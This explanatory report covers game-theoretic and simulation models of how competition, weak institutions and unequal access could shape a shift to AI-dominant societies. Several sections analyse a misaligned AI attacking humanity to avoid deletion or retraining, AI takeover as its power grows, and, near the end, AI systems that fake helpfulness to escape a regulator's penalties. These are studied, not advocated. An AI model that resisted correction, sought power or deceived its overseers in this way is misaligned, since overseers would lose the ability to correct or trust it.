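# How competition, weak institutions and unequal access could shape the transition to AI-dominant societies

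## What an AI-dominant society is, and what idealised models leave out

An AI-dominant society is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce most economic output and make or shape most of the important decisions. No such society exists yet. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study the idea because AI systems are doing a growing share of paid work, and because the change may be hard to reverse once people have given up the jobs, skills and positions that now let them influence events. The term covers both societies in which everyone lives well and societies in which many people cannot afford food.

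Some writing on the subject describes coexistence, a lasting arrangement in which people and AI systems both get much of what they seek and neither destroys or subjugates the other. These accounts tend to assume that someone enforces agreements, gains spread widely and there is time to correct mistakes. It is much less clear how much of these accounts still applies when rivals compete, institutions fail to enforce their rules and only some people have capable AI.

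### Who works, who decides, who benefits

Discussions of an AI future often treat three questions as one: who does the work, who makes the decisions, and who gets the benefits. In a hypothetical country, AI systems run the farms, warehouses and hospitals, while twelve ministers set the taxes and command the police. Most of the income goes to the shareholders of four companies, many of whom live abroad. Whether this country is AI-dominant depends on who makes the decisions. If the ministers weigh the options themselves, it is a heavily automated country with a human government. It becomes AI-dominant when they sign whatever an AI system drafts, even if the constitution stays the same.

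Published scenarios combine the answers in different ways. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. In the "replacement doctrine", some experts expect AI to do nearly all productive work while people stay in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. At least some people would then keep the benefits of work they no longer do.

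*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares three ways of dividing all future resources. Humans could get everything, "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds with much stronger interests at stake than a human has) could get everything, or the super-beneficiaries could get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. The paper suggests that, by ordinary human standards, the third option could be at least 90 per cent as desirable as the first, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically rich. This estimate assumes that the wealth arrives and that humans keep their share, and it leaves open who would be in charge.

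Handing decisions to AI does not settle who decides. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A practical test of who decides is therefore whether anyone could take the decision back.

### AI in December 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" of September 2026. By December 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluator METR in which the length of task that AI could complete alone rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI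 laboratories. Software development has therefore moved some way towards AI dominance in who does the work, but people still own the laboratories and hold the offices that govern them.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have argued for decades about how much a theory may assume away, and the American philosopher John Rawls set the terms of the current debate. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes society as a cooperative venture in which everyone gains from working together but would like a larger share of the gain. He then imagines a "well-ordered" society, where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too, and where the main institutions generally satisfy those principles and people know that they do.

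Ideal theory works out the principles for such a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives its two simplifying assumptions. The first, full compliance, is that citizens and states are generally willing to follow the rules, so the theory sets aside crime and aggressive war. The second, favourable circumstances, is that no one is too hungry to reason morally and no state is failing. Non-ideal theory drops one or both assumptions, so it covers cases where some people break the rules (partial compliance) or the society is too poor or too damaged to carry them out.

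A standard criticism of ideal theory is that it helps people recognise a breach of its principles but doesn't tell them how to respond. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, illustrates this with Sandra, a rich citizen of an unjust country who works out how much she should give to end poverty if everyone else gave their fair share too. Nobody else gives, and she could rescue many more people at little cost to herself, so her fair share seems too little. In another case, Jason could help keep an activist out of prison if enough people joined his protest. Nobody will join, so even his fair share of protesting seems pointless. A theory that assumes full compliance doesn't tell Sandra or Jason what to do when others don't comply.

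Rawls replies, in a passage Valentini quotes, that ideal theory provides the only basis for a systematic grasp of such problems. Reformers need some picture of a just arrangement to know what they are working towards. But "only" is too strong, since people could see that slavery was unjust without a theory of the perfect society. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that working out what would happen if everyone followed a set of rules gives a baseline for measuring the harm from each departure.

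The weaker version is also the one that applies to AI. The analogy with Rawls is loose, because he was asking what justice requires, whereas models of coexistence are mostly meant to predict what people and AI systems would do. But like his ideal theory, a model that assumes compliance leaves out what happens when somebody cheats.

### Four assumptions behind peaceful coexistence

Idealised models of coexistence tend to share four assumptions, all of which appear in Bostrom and Shulman's list of proposals. They present the list as tentative and discuss many of the ways their ideas could fail.

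Agreements hold because something enforces them. Giving AI systems property and contract rights, for instance, would achieve little without courts to uphold the contracts. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems engineered to enforce a treaty, a constitution or a law permanently. Two parties who distrust each other might build one jointly, using a design both can understand, but this fails if one party cannot spot a hidden flaw the other has planted. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated party could inspect it, but this fails if the less sophisticated party cannot build one that is good enough. Either way, the less sophisticated party needs considerable skill. Bostrom and Shulman also note that such bots could permanently enforce tyranny as well as minority rights.

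Models also tend to treat humans as a single party, with one player called "humanity" facing one called "AI", which keeps the mathematics manageable. Bostrom and Shulman's 0.01 per cent likewise goes to "humans", and the figure does not show how billions of people would divide it.

They discuss that division separately, and their answer is the source of the assumption that gains are broadly shared. They propose that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, and that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible wealth, for example 10 per cent, with a broad distribution. They present this as a goal that somebody would have to achieve, whereas a model that starts from shared gains assumes it has already been achieved.

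The remaining assumption is that steps are reversible. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. Without room for correction, one early mistake can produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

### Competition, weak institutions and unequal access

Three non-ideal conditions put pressure on these assumptions. The first is competition, meaning rivalry in which a company or state loses ground by holding back while others press on. It breaks the assumption that humans are a single party and weakens the assumption of reversibility. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control to AI, and possibly to become uncompetitive. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which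 people stop training for a task once they expect AI to take it over. A firm that later wanted to return the task to human experts might find no one trained to do it.

Idealised models assume that agreements are enforced. That assumption fails where institutions are weak, meaning that courts, regulators and legislatures cannot detect breaches, punish them or correct mistakes. For example, Kulveit and colleagues noted in January 2025 that employers who hired a person took on obligations covering minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, but had few equivalent obligations if they used an AI system for the same job.

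Unequal access means that some people, companies or countries can use capable AI and others cannot. The assumption of broadly shared gains then fails. A wide enough gap also makes agreements unenforceable, because nobody can make the stronger side keep them. The "dominance doctrine" in the survey by Amadori and colleagues describes the extreme case. It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will use it to speed up further AI research, widen the lead, and gain a military advantage large enough to neutralise every rival easily. Adherents of the replacement doctrine do not expect AI to enable weapons of that kind, so the danger from unequal access depends partly on which doctrine is right about the technology.

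Even under bad laws and selfish rulers, people have had a rough safeguard in human leverage, which is their power to win concessions because others need their work, taxes, votes, military service or consent. Dockworkers can win a pay rise by striking because ships sit idle without them. If automated cranes did their work, the same strike would cost the port nothing. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of modern political life to this need for people. States that depended on educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause gradual disempowerment by removing this dependence piece by piece, without any AI system seizing power.

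Disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over the systems they depend on, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if people start with all the income and their incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, they end up with 2 per cent of total income, and most economic activity serves somebody or something else. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, however rich the economy looks. If AI-run businesses bid up the prices of land and energy until the cost of living triples, a household whose income has doubled is poorer than before.

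Researchers disagree about how bad relative disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. Bostrom and Shulman's 0.01 per cent split looks like an extreme case of it, at least in economic terms, yet they think it might suit people very well. The disagreement is partly about values, namely whether steering the future matters apart from living well in it, and partly about safety. A small share is fine as long as someone protects it, but people without leverage have few ways to make anyone protect it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reserve "permanent" disempowerment for cases where people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence, and note that this could happen amid continued material prosperity.

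### How the three conditions change a simple game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. In a made-up example, two firms can each keep or drop the human reviewers who check their AI systems. Each firm earns a profit of 3 if both keep their reviewers and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping its reviewers whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to drop them. A firm that then brought its reviewers back alone would fall from 2 to 1, even though both firms would earn more if both kept them.

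Each non-ideal condition corresponds to a change in this game. If a single owner held both firms, there would be no competition and the owner would keep all the reviewers, because the combined profit is 6 with both sets of reviewers, 5 with one and 4 with none. If the firms are rivals, a regulator could instead fine any firm it catches dropping its reviewers 2. When the regulator catches a share *p* of offenders, a firm that drops its reviewers while its rival keeps them can expect to earn 4 − 2*p*. This is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping them only if *p* is above one half. The threshold is the same if the rival has already dropped its reviewers (2 − 2*p* against 1). Both firms therefore keep their reviewers if the regulator catches 60 per cent of offenders, and drop them if it catches 40 per cent.

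Now suppose one firm has exclusive use of a better AI model, which adds 2 to its profit whenever it drops its reviewers. If it alone dropped them, it would earn 6. Even if it were certain to be fined, it would earn 4, more than the 3 it would earn by keeping them, so a fine of this size would not deter it at any detection rate.

### Choosing and comparing the cases

This report applies the same procedure to nine cases from research and recent history. Two are idealised models that serve as the baseline. Five are accounts of how the transition could go worse, which add competition, weak institutions or unequal access in different combinations. The other two are real events from 2026: the institutional response to a run of incidents with AI agents, and US restrictions on access to certain AI models. The cases were chosen for range and are not a random sample, so the number that end badly does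 not show how likely a bad outcome is.

We can judge how much a factor matters by changing it while holding the others fixed. A formal model lets us do this exactly, but nobody can rerun 2026 with a stronger regulator, so comparisons for real events rest on argument and are weaker. Even in a model, a factor's effect can depend on the values of the others. Raising the detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent preserves human review when the two firms are equals, but when one firm has a better model, it drops its reviewers at either rate. Economists call a related difficulty the problem of the second best, in which fixing one fault while others remain may not improve things and sometimes makes them worse.

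## Property and contract rights for AI as a route to peaceful coexistence

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting capable AI systems own property, sign contracts and sue, as companies can. Their aim is to protect people, and they argue that an AI system that can buy what it wants has less reason to seize it. This argument depends on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

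The proposal concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals other than those their developers or users intend. Salib and Goldstein accept that banning the development of such systems might be wise if feasible, but they ask what the law could do if the systems appear anyway.

### Why both sides would attack

AI systems are currently property, so their owners may copy, retrain or delete them at will. A company would gain by replacing an AI system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The first system could not pursue its own goals once deleted, so it would have reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, which would give the system reason to disable them too.

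Salib and Goldstein reduce this standoff to a game between two players, humans and AIs, who each choose to attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
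| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI ignores humans, they get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does. The AI faces the same choice, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets 1,000 when both attack but would get 3,000 if neither did.

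The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. That order is based on the assumptions that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking first beats defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the starting position, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict without law and the hardest of these games to escape.

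Threats of punishment would not help. An AI system that already expects deletion has nothing further to lose by breaking the law.

### Why protection from deletion is fragile

An obvious remedy is to forbid owners to delete their AI systems. Salib and Goldstein's second game includes such a law, but people may still make an AI system work almost entirely for human ends. If it obeys, it gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. Peace holds because the AI would get only 1,000 from war, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

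This peace lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they let it pursue its own goals, its payoff would be 5,000 from attacking but only 3,000 from cooperating.

The result also depends on the exact numbers. The AI's 1,500 comes out of the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a one-sided attack. The AI must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If humans would gain only 3,999 from a one-sided attack, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division satisfies both sides. For example, if the AI gets 1,001, the humans are left with 2,998 and would rather leave the AI alone, in which case the AI does best by attacking.

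Trust is also a problem. People lose whatever the AI gains under this arrangement, so they always have a reason to repeal the protection. An AI system that expects repeal faces the same incentives as in the first game.

### How repeated trade makes peace pay

Trade can leave both sides better off. In the trade game that Salib and Goldstein use, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a party that takes the goods or the money and gives nothing in return gets 5, and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody trades. If the contract is enforceable, the victim can sue and both parties end up with 2, so cheating yields less than the 3 from an honest trade.

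A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack could leave no court to hear the case and nobody to bring it. Ordinary bargains are small enough to enforce, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and might then design another. Property rights would stop the system's owner or a government from taking the computing time back. Tort rights, which let a victim sue for damage, would stop people from opening negotiations by threatening to destroy the system.

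Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round the two sides can trade and get 3 each, or one can attack, which ends the game with 5,000 for the attacker and 0 for the victim. After 1,667 rounds of trade each side has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking, so peace is now an equilibrium.

That figure depends on an unusual scoring rule, under which an attacker's total is 5,000 regardless of what it has already earned. An AI that attacked after 1,666 rounds would therefore gain only 2. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier profits and take the 5,000 as well. Past trade would then do nothing to deter an attack, and peace would last only while the remaining trade was worth more than 5,000.

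This condition is hard to meet if people or AI systems discount the future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and suggest that it would generally just require more rounds. But if each side values every round 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of 3s is worth only about 3,000. The break-even discount rate is about 0.06 per cent a round. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. Peace could survive roughly a one-in-five chance each year that the relationship breaks down if the two sides trade daily, but a chance of less than one in a hundred if they trade monthly. These figures depend on the invented payoffs, but with other payoffs too, frequent, valuable trade supports peace and an expectation that trade will soon end undermines it.

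Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for everyone but only if each player trusts the other to cooperate. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by attacking once it puts the chance of being attacked above 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI systems can threaten anyone. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

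Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. But the parties in these cases were all human, and none could copy itself or expect to stop needing the other.

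### How capable the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to "moderately powerful" AI, meaning systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, that might win or lose a war against humanity. People don't need to bargain with a weak system because they can switch it off. An extremely powerful system could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would have nothing to buy from it.

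The range could be wider than it looks because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. For example, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour might be able to complete her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant who charges $300 an hour would need a full hour. The lawyer is still better off hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could spend its computing time on primes.

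Property and contract rights can lead to peaceful coexistence only if human workers don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Suppose a technician needs 3 units of energy a day for food and heating, and a robot can do the same repairs with 1 unit. If energy is the only scarce resource, nobody will pay the technician more than 1 unit, which is too little to live on. If the robot also ties up chips that could earn 5 units elsewhere, its repairs cost 6 units, and the technician can earn up to 6. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

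*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a reason to expect wages to fall below what people need. Software is cheap to copy, and manufacturers can keep building hardware, within the limits of natural resources, as long as an extra digital worker earns more than it costs. Wages could then fall towards the cost of running a machine. Comparative advantage implies that some exchange would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

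Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, which could make chips scarcer than energy again. They add that as AI makes other goods cheap, a larger share of spending could go to work that still needs people, much as spending moved away from farming in the twentieth century. They also speculate that AI systems might prefer to have people do certain jobs.

Carl Shulman doubts that a preference for human service would save many jobs, even among human customers. He uses nannies as an example in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview about AI that can do nearly all human work. A robot nanny could be available day and night and draw on experience with millions of children. He argues that few parents would spend all day looking after someone else's child to pay for a worse human nanny for their own.

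The disagreement is largely about which resource will stay scarce, and for how long. If that resource is energy or land, most people would need income from property or public payments, both of which depend on the law.

### Many companies and unreliable courts

The games treat humanity as a single player, which Salib and Goldstein defend as standard practice in models of war. But they also point out that an AI company keeps the benefits of shutting down a misaligned system, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on others. Suppose a shutdown benefits the company by 100 and carries a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that would harm the world by 100,000. The expected harm is 1,000. If the company would bear only a hundredth of that, its expected loss is 10, so it goes ahead, even though this leaves the world as a whole 900 worse off on average.

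The more companies there are, the harder it is for an AI system to trust "humans" as a group. If 20 companies each have an independent 3.5 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 51 per cent. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, an AI that treats an attack by any company as an attack by humanity does better to strike first. Companies racing one another would have even less reason to let an AI spend computing time on its own goals.

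*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay, replays the first game with one AI laboratory in place of humanity. While the AI still depends on the laboratory's chips and staff, it gets 4,000 from peace and only 1,500 from a one-sided attack, so peace is an equilibrium. Once the AI can survive alone, a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to it, and mutual attack becomes the only equilibrium. Competition helps in one way, by making an attack less attractive to the laboratory, which may fall behind its rivals if it destroys its own AI. The laboratory therefore gains only 2,000 from a one-sided attack, compared with humanity's 5,000 in the first game. However, the essay does not model the rivals as players, and its payoffs are hypothetical, like those in the first game.

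Salib and Goldstein's answer to competition would be a law that binds every company, but its effect depends on enforcement. In their trade game, cheating an honest partner brings a payoff of 5 if the courts do nothing and 2 if they act. When courts enforce two thirds of contracts, cheating brings 3 on average, the same as honesty. Below two thirds, cheating an honest partner brings more than honesty does. Below one half, cheating brings more whatever the other party does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Each side then gets 1 a round, so peace would have to last more than 5,000 rounds, instead of 1,667, to bring more than an attack.

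Courts might also enforce contracts for people but not for AI systems, or a government might tax away whatever the systems earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that immigrants without a vote and foreign companies face the same danger, yet courts enforce their contracts and few governments tax them out of business, because doing so would end a profitable relationship. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign company has human owners and often a government that will protest on its behalf, while an AI system might have only its trading partners to defend it.

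### AI power that keeps growing

The rights that make an AI system willing to trade also let it grow rich and buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful system might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win a war easily, and then attack. Without the rights, people would have faced a war sooner but with some chance of winning.

Their own illustration of war shows how people's share of a peaceful deal could shrink as AI's chance of winning rises. If war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better than fighting. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent and the humans 8 per cent. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it might leave people with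 little more than 8 per cent.

People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while the odds were even. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap because both sides gain from it. Trade can do this only if the economy grows fast enough. In this example, the economy must grow more than fivefold before 8 per cent of it is worth more than 40 per cent of today's. People must also trust that they will receive their share.

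Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some rights that people have. AI systems would have no right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep their activities private. They might have to report how they used their computing power and face penalties based on how much power a breach gained them. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so that starting a war would still harm the AI. The reporting rules would need a regulator that could catch violations by systems at least as capable as its own staff, and the same regulator would become less adequate as AI power grew.

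### A tiny share of a vast economy

The split that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent also appears in the 2020 paper, where Shulman and Bostrom present it as a compromise between moral views. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, it is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. They think people would also give up little by ordinary human standards, so someone unsure which view is right loses little by accepting the split.

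The human side of this depends on enormous growth. A 0.01 per cent share would equal today's entire world output only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold, or doubled about 13 times. That would take more than 300 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or a little over 13 years if the economy doubled every year. After ten doublings, the economy would be about 1,000 times its present size, but the share would be worth only a tenth of today's output.

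In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people now use, and that capturing 5 to 10 per cent of it would raise energy use roughly a thousandfold. To grow 10,000-fold, the economy would therefore have to produce far more from each unit of energy or expand into space, where he thinks much of it would eventually go.

### Whether people would keep what they own

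Shulman and Bostrom think such a division would be hard to maintain because digital minds could multiply far faster than people. If everyone received the same basic income, the cost would soon exhaust public funds, or the payment would fall to what it costs to run a machine. If every mind had a vote, digital minds could outvote people on taxes and property law. Governments could respond by requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside money for its upkeep, or by making copies share their creator's vote. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though they question whether designing minds to consent is acceptable.

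People could lose economic control even if nobody broke or changed the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. They lost that position over the next century or two, in many countries without violence. Most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new businesses, and a landowner could not easily buy a stake in all of them. Founders and managers understood these businesses better than investors did, and kept part of the gains. People who own today's land and shares could face the same problem if AI systems founded and ran the new firms. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would make it easier for AI systems to do so, because they could keep and reinvest their profits.

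Small losses in people's share of the economy compound. If AI systems take a tenth of what remains in each round of growth, people who start with everything have 35 per cent after ten rounds and 0.01 per cent after about 87. Owning firms may also give people less control than it appears to. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which firms run entirely by AI drive out firms that rely on human decisions, so owners who insisted on making decisions themselves would lose money.

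People can grow richer even as their share of wealth shrinks, and many descendants of aristocrats live more comfortably than their ancestors did. If the economy doubles in each of those ten rounds, the 35 per cent that people still own is worth more than 350 times what they had at the start, so their wealth rises despite their relative disempowerment. They become poorer in absolute terms if courts stop protecting their property, or if the economy grows by less than about 11 per cent a round, which is too little to make up for the lost tenth.

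These totals also leave out how wealth is distributed among people. A family with no land, shares or savings gains nothing when other people's wealth grows. If its members also cannot earn a living wage, they depend on public payments, and therefore on the state still having some reason to support them.

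## A simulation of mutual benefit under governance

In Salib and Goldstein's games, people and AI systems start as opponents who need a reason not to fight. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models them as partners who already meet each other's needs, and asks how much governance keeps the partnership going. AI systems provide memory, prediction and physical help, while people provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

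Chakraborty argues against treating AI as an obedient servant, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Obedience is little help when instructions are incomplete or people disagree about what they want. Chakraborty's alternative is "conditional mutualism under governance". In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both species gain, as when bees feed on nectar and pollinate flowers. The relationship between people and AI is conditional because one side may start to exploit the other when circumstances change. Governance includes anything meant to prevent such exploitation, from laws and audits to the ability to reverse an AI system's decisions.

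### Five terms in one objective

The theory gives every person and every AI system three scores, for physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI system also has a score for its own development. A single formula then rates the whole society:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each term counts.

Chakraborty calls S safety or stability, but in the equations it restrains the viability, trust and legitimacy scores. S falls with the square of each score, and falls further when connected people or AI systems have very different scores. It is therefore highest when every score is zero.

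U represents mutual benefit. A person and an AI system in contact add to U according to how well each supplies what the other wants. This match is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each direction. If an AI system reads a clinic's scans very well (0.9) and the clinic's data are moderately useful to the system (0.5), the match is 0.7. If the AI system got everything it wanted and the clinic got nothing, the match would still be 0.5 and would count as a benefit to both. U also includes outside support, which raises it regardless of how well partners match.

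R is reversibility, which penalizes escalation that would be hard to undo. Governance enters the formula through this term. D is developmental freedom, which rewards AI growth at first and then penalizes it more and more as growth continues. C is conflict, which lowers J.

### Always uphill

Society always moves in the direction that raises J fastest, so J can never fall. Society stops at a local peak of J, and if there are several, the starting point determines which one it reaches.

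Chakraborty proves a condition under which society ends at the same point from any start and returns there after any disturbance. Mutual benefit reinforces itself, because a thriving partner helps the other to thrive, while self-limits, governance and the conflict penalty dampen this effect. The condition is that the damping at its weakest is stronger than the reinforcement at its strongest. More governance makes this condition easier to meet, but a heavier conflict penalty does too, so a society can be stable in this sense without being a good place to live.

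A case with one variable shows how greater stability can mean lower well-being. If we leave out the brake that grows with AI development, overall well-being x changes at the rate b − Ax, where b is outside support and A is the strength of the remaining brakes minus that of mutual reinforcement. Well-being stops changing at x* = b/A. When both b and A are positive, a larger A makes well-being settle faster but at a lower level.

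Suppose b is 1, self-limits are 0.8 and mutual reinforcement is 0.6. Then A is 0.2 and x* is 5. Adding governance of 0.8 raises A to 1.0 and cuts x* to 1. Society now recovers five times as fast, halving the effect of a disturbance in 0.7 time units instead of 3.5, but it returns to a level only one fifth as high.

Governance becomes worth this drawback if mutual reinforcement might grow. If reinforcement reaches 0.8, it cancels out the self-limits, and x rises forever without governance. With governance, x* only rises from 1 to 1.25. The best amount of governance would be just enough to keep A above zero with some margin.

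### The simulated societies

Chakraborty's simulations reduce society to four quantities: average human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index is high when the first three are all high and conflict is low. The domination index measures how far AI development exceeds human viability and governance.

| | No governance | Baseline governance | Too much governance |
|---|---|---|---|
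| **Coexistence index** | 0.320 | 0.991 | 0.352 |
| **Domination index** | 0.452 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Conflict** | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.207 |
| **Recovery time** | 41.4 | 23.2 | 67.8 |

In the simulation, human viability collapses and AI dominates when there is no governance. Too much governance prevents domination but holds back AI development, and conflict is more than three times the baseline level.

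Chakraborty also varied the starting levels of AI development and governance over a 35 by 35 grid. Of the 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7.0 per cent to "low-benefit lock-in", in which society gets stuck with a partnership that yields little. The starting level of AI development mattered more than the starting level of governance. Low or moderate AI development led to coexistence at most levels of governance. High AI development usually led to domination, and in this model strong institutions seldom prevented it. A grid with more high-AI starting points would have produced more domination, so the percentages should not be read as the odds of each outcome.

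Three different outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the proof, which allows only one when its condition holds. Either the condition fails in these runs or the simulated equations differ from those in the proof. The paper does not give the simulation's equations or parameter values, though Chakraborty promises to release the code.

Strict governance scores low partly because the coexistence index counts AI development as a good. The index averaged 0.513 in the grid runs that ended in AI domination, compared with 0.352 for the over-governed society, in which AI dominated nobody. A reader who cared most about avoiding domination would reverse that ranking. The extra conflict and slower recovery are better evidence against strict governance, since neither depends on treating AI development as desirable.

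Chakraborty drew parameter values at random and calculated how much each parameter mattered to the coexistence index. The benefit to humans scored 0.241, the benefit to AI 0.227, conflict caused by asymmetry between the two 0.215, and the governance return rate, apparently the speed at which governance builds back up, 0.179. The top three scores are too close for their order to mean much. Tests that varied one parameter at a time are more informative. Raising the benefit to humans from a very low level moved society abruptly from near-domination to coexistence. Raising the benefit to AI also helped at first, but past a certain point AI began to dominate.

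Under baseline governance, society recovered from shocks to trust, physical conditions or governance in 4.0 to 7.4 time units. With too much governance, recovery from a shock to governance took 85.0 units. In the one-variable case, by contrast, more governance meant faster recovery. Governance is a fixed restraint in that case, but in the simulation a shock can reduce it, and it then has to recover.

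### What a shared objective leaves out

Chakraborty's theory assumes that everyone pursues the same objective, which leaves out rivalry. The two firms in the earlier example dropped their human reviewers because each pursued its own profit. They would have kept the reviewers if both had pursued their combined profit.

A shared objective also rules out a parasitic relationship, in which an AI system thrives on people's resources while harming them. If extra AI development slows human gains by some amount, extra human well-being must slow AI development by the same amount. The simulation has separate settings for the benefit to humans and the benefit to AI, so it may relax this rule, which would help explain how AI comes to dominate there. But it still contains no companies or states that could gain by not cooperating.

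Unequal access cannot appear in the simulation either, because it represents all humans with one average. An average viability of 1 could mean that everyone has 1, or that half the people have 1.9 and the other half 0.1. The full theory includes individuals, some of whom could have no contact with AI. However, its S term pulls the scores of connected people together, so gaps between them tend to shrink by assumption.

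Runaway growth is also impossible in the model. If mutual reinforcement exceeds all the brakes by 1 in the one-variable case, A is −1 and x would grow forever without a further limit. Subtracting just 0.01x³ from the growth rate, the kind of limit Chakraborty builds in, stops x at about 10.5. The model therefore can't represent an AI system that keeps accelerating, however weak its governance.

Chakraborty chose the parameters rather than estimating them from data, and describes the simulations as stress tests of a stylised model. The simulations make it plausible that governance can be too weak or too strong, but they can't show what strength of governance would be useful in any real society.

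### When strict penalties backfire

In other models, governance also stops being useful beyond some point, even though AI development isn't counted as a good. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems, in which the types that make the most copies of themselves take over. In its example, a helpful system spends 10 per cent of its resources on serving people, which leaves less for copying. A regulator cuts the growth of any system it judges to be self-serving, but it judges wrongly one time in ten. A third type of system spends 15 per cent of its resources on looking helpful and always escapes the penalty.

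With a penalty of 10 per cent, self-serving systems grow fastest. At 30 per cent, helpful systems do. At 90 per cent, systems that only pretend to be helpful grow fastest, because helpful systems lose too much to mistaken penalties to keep up. Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

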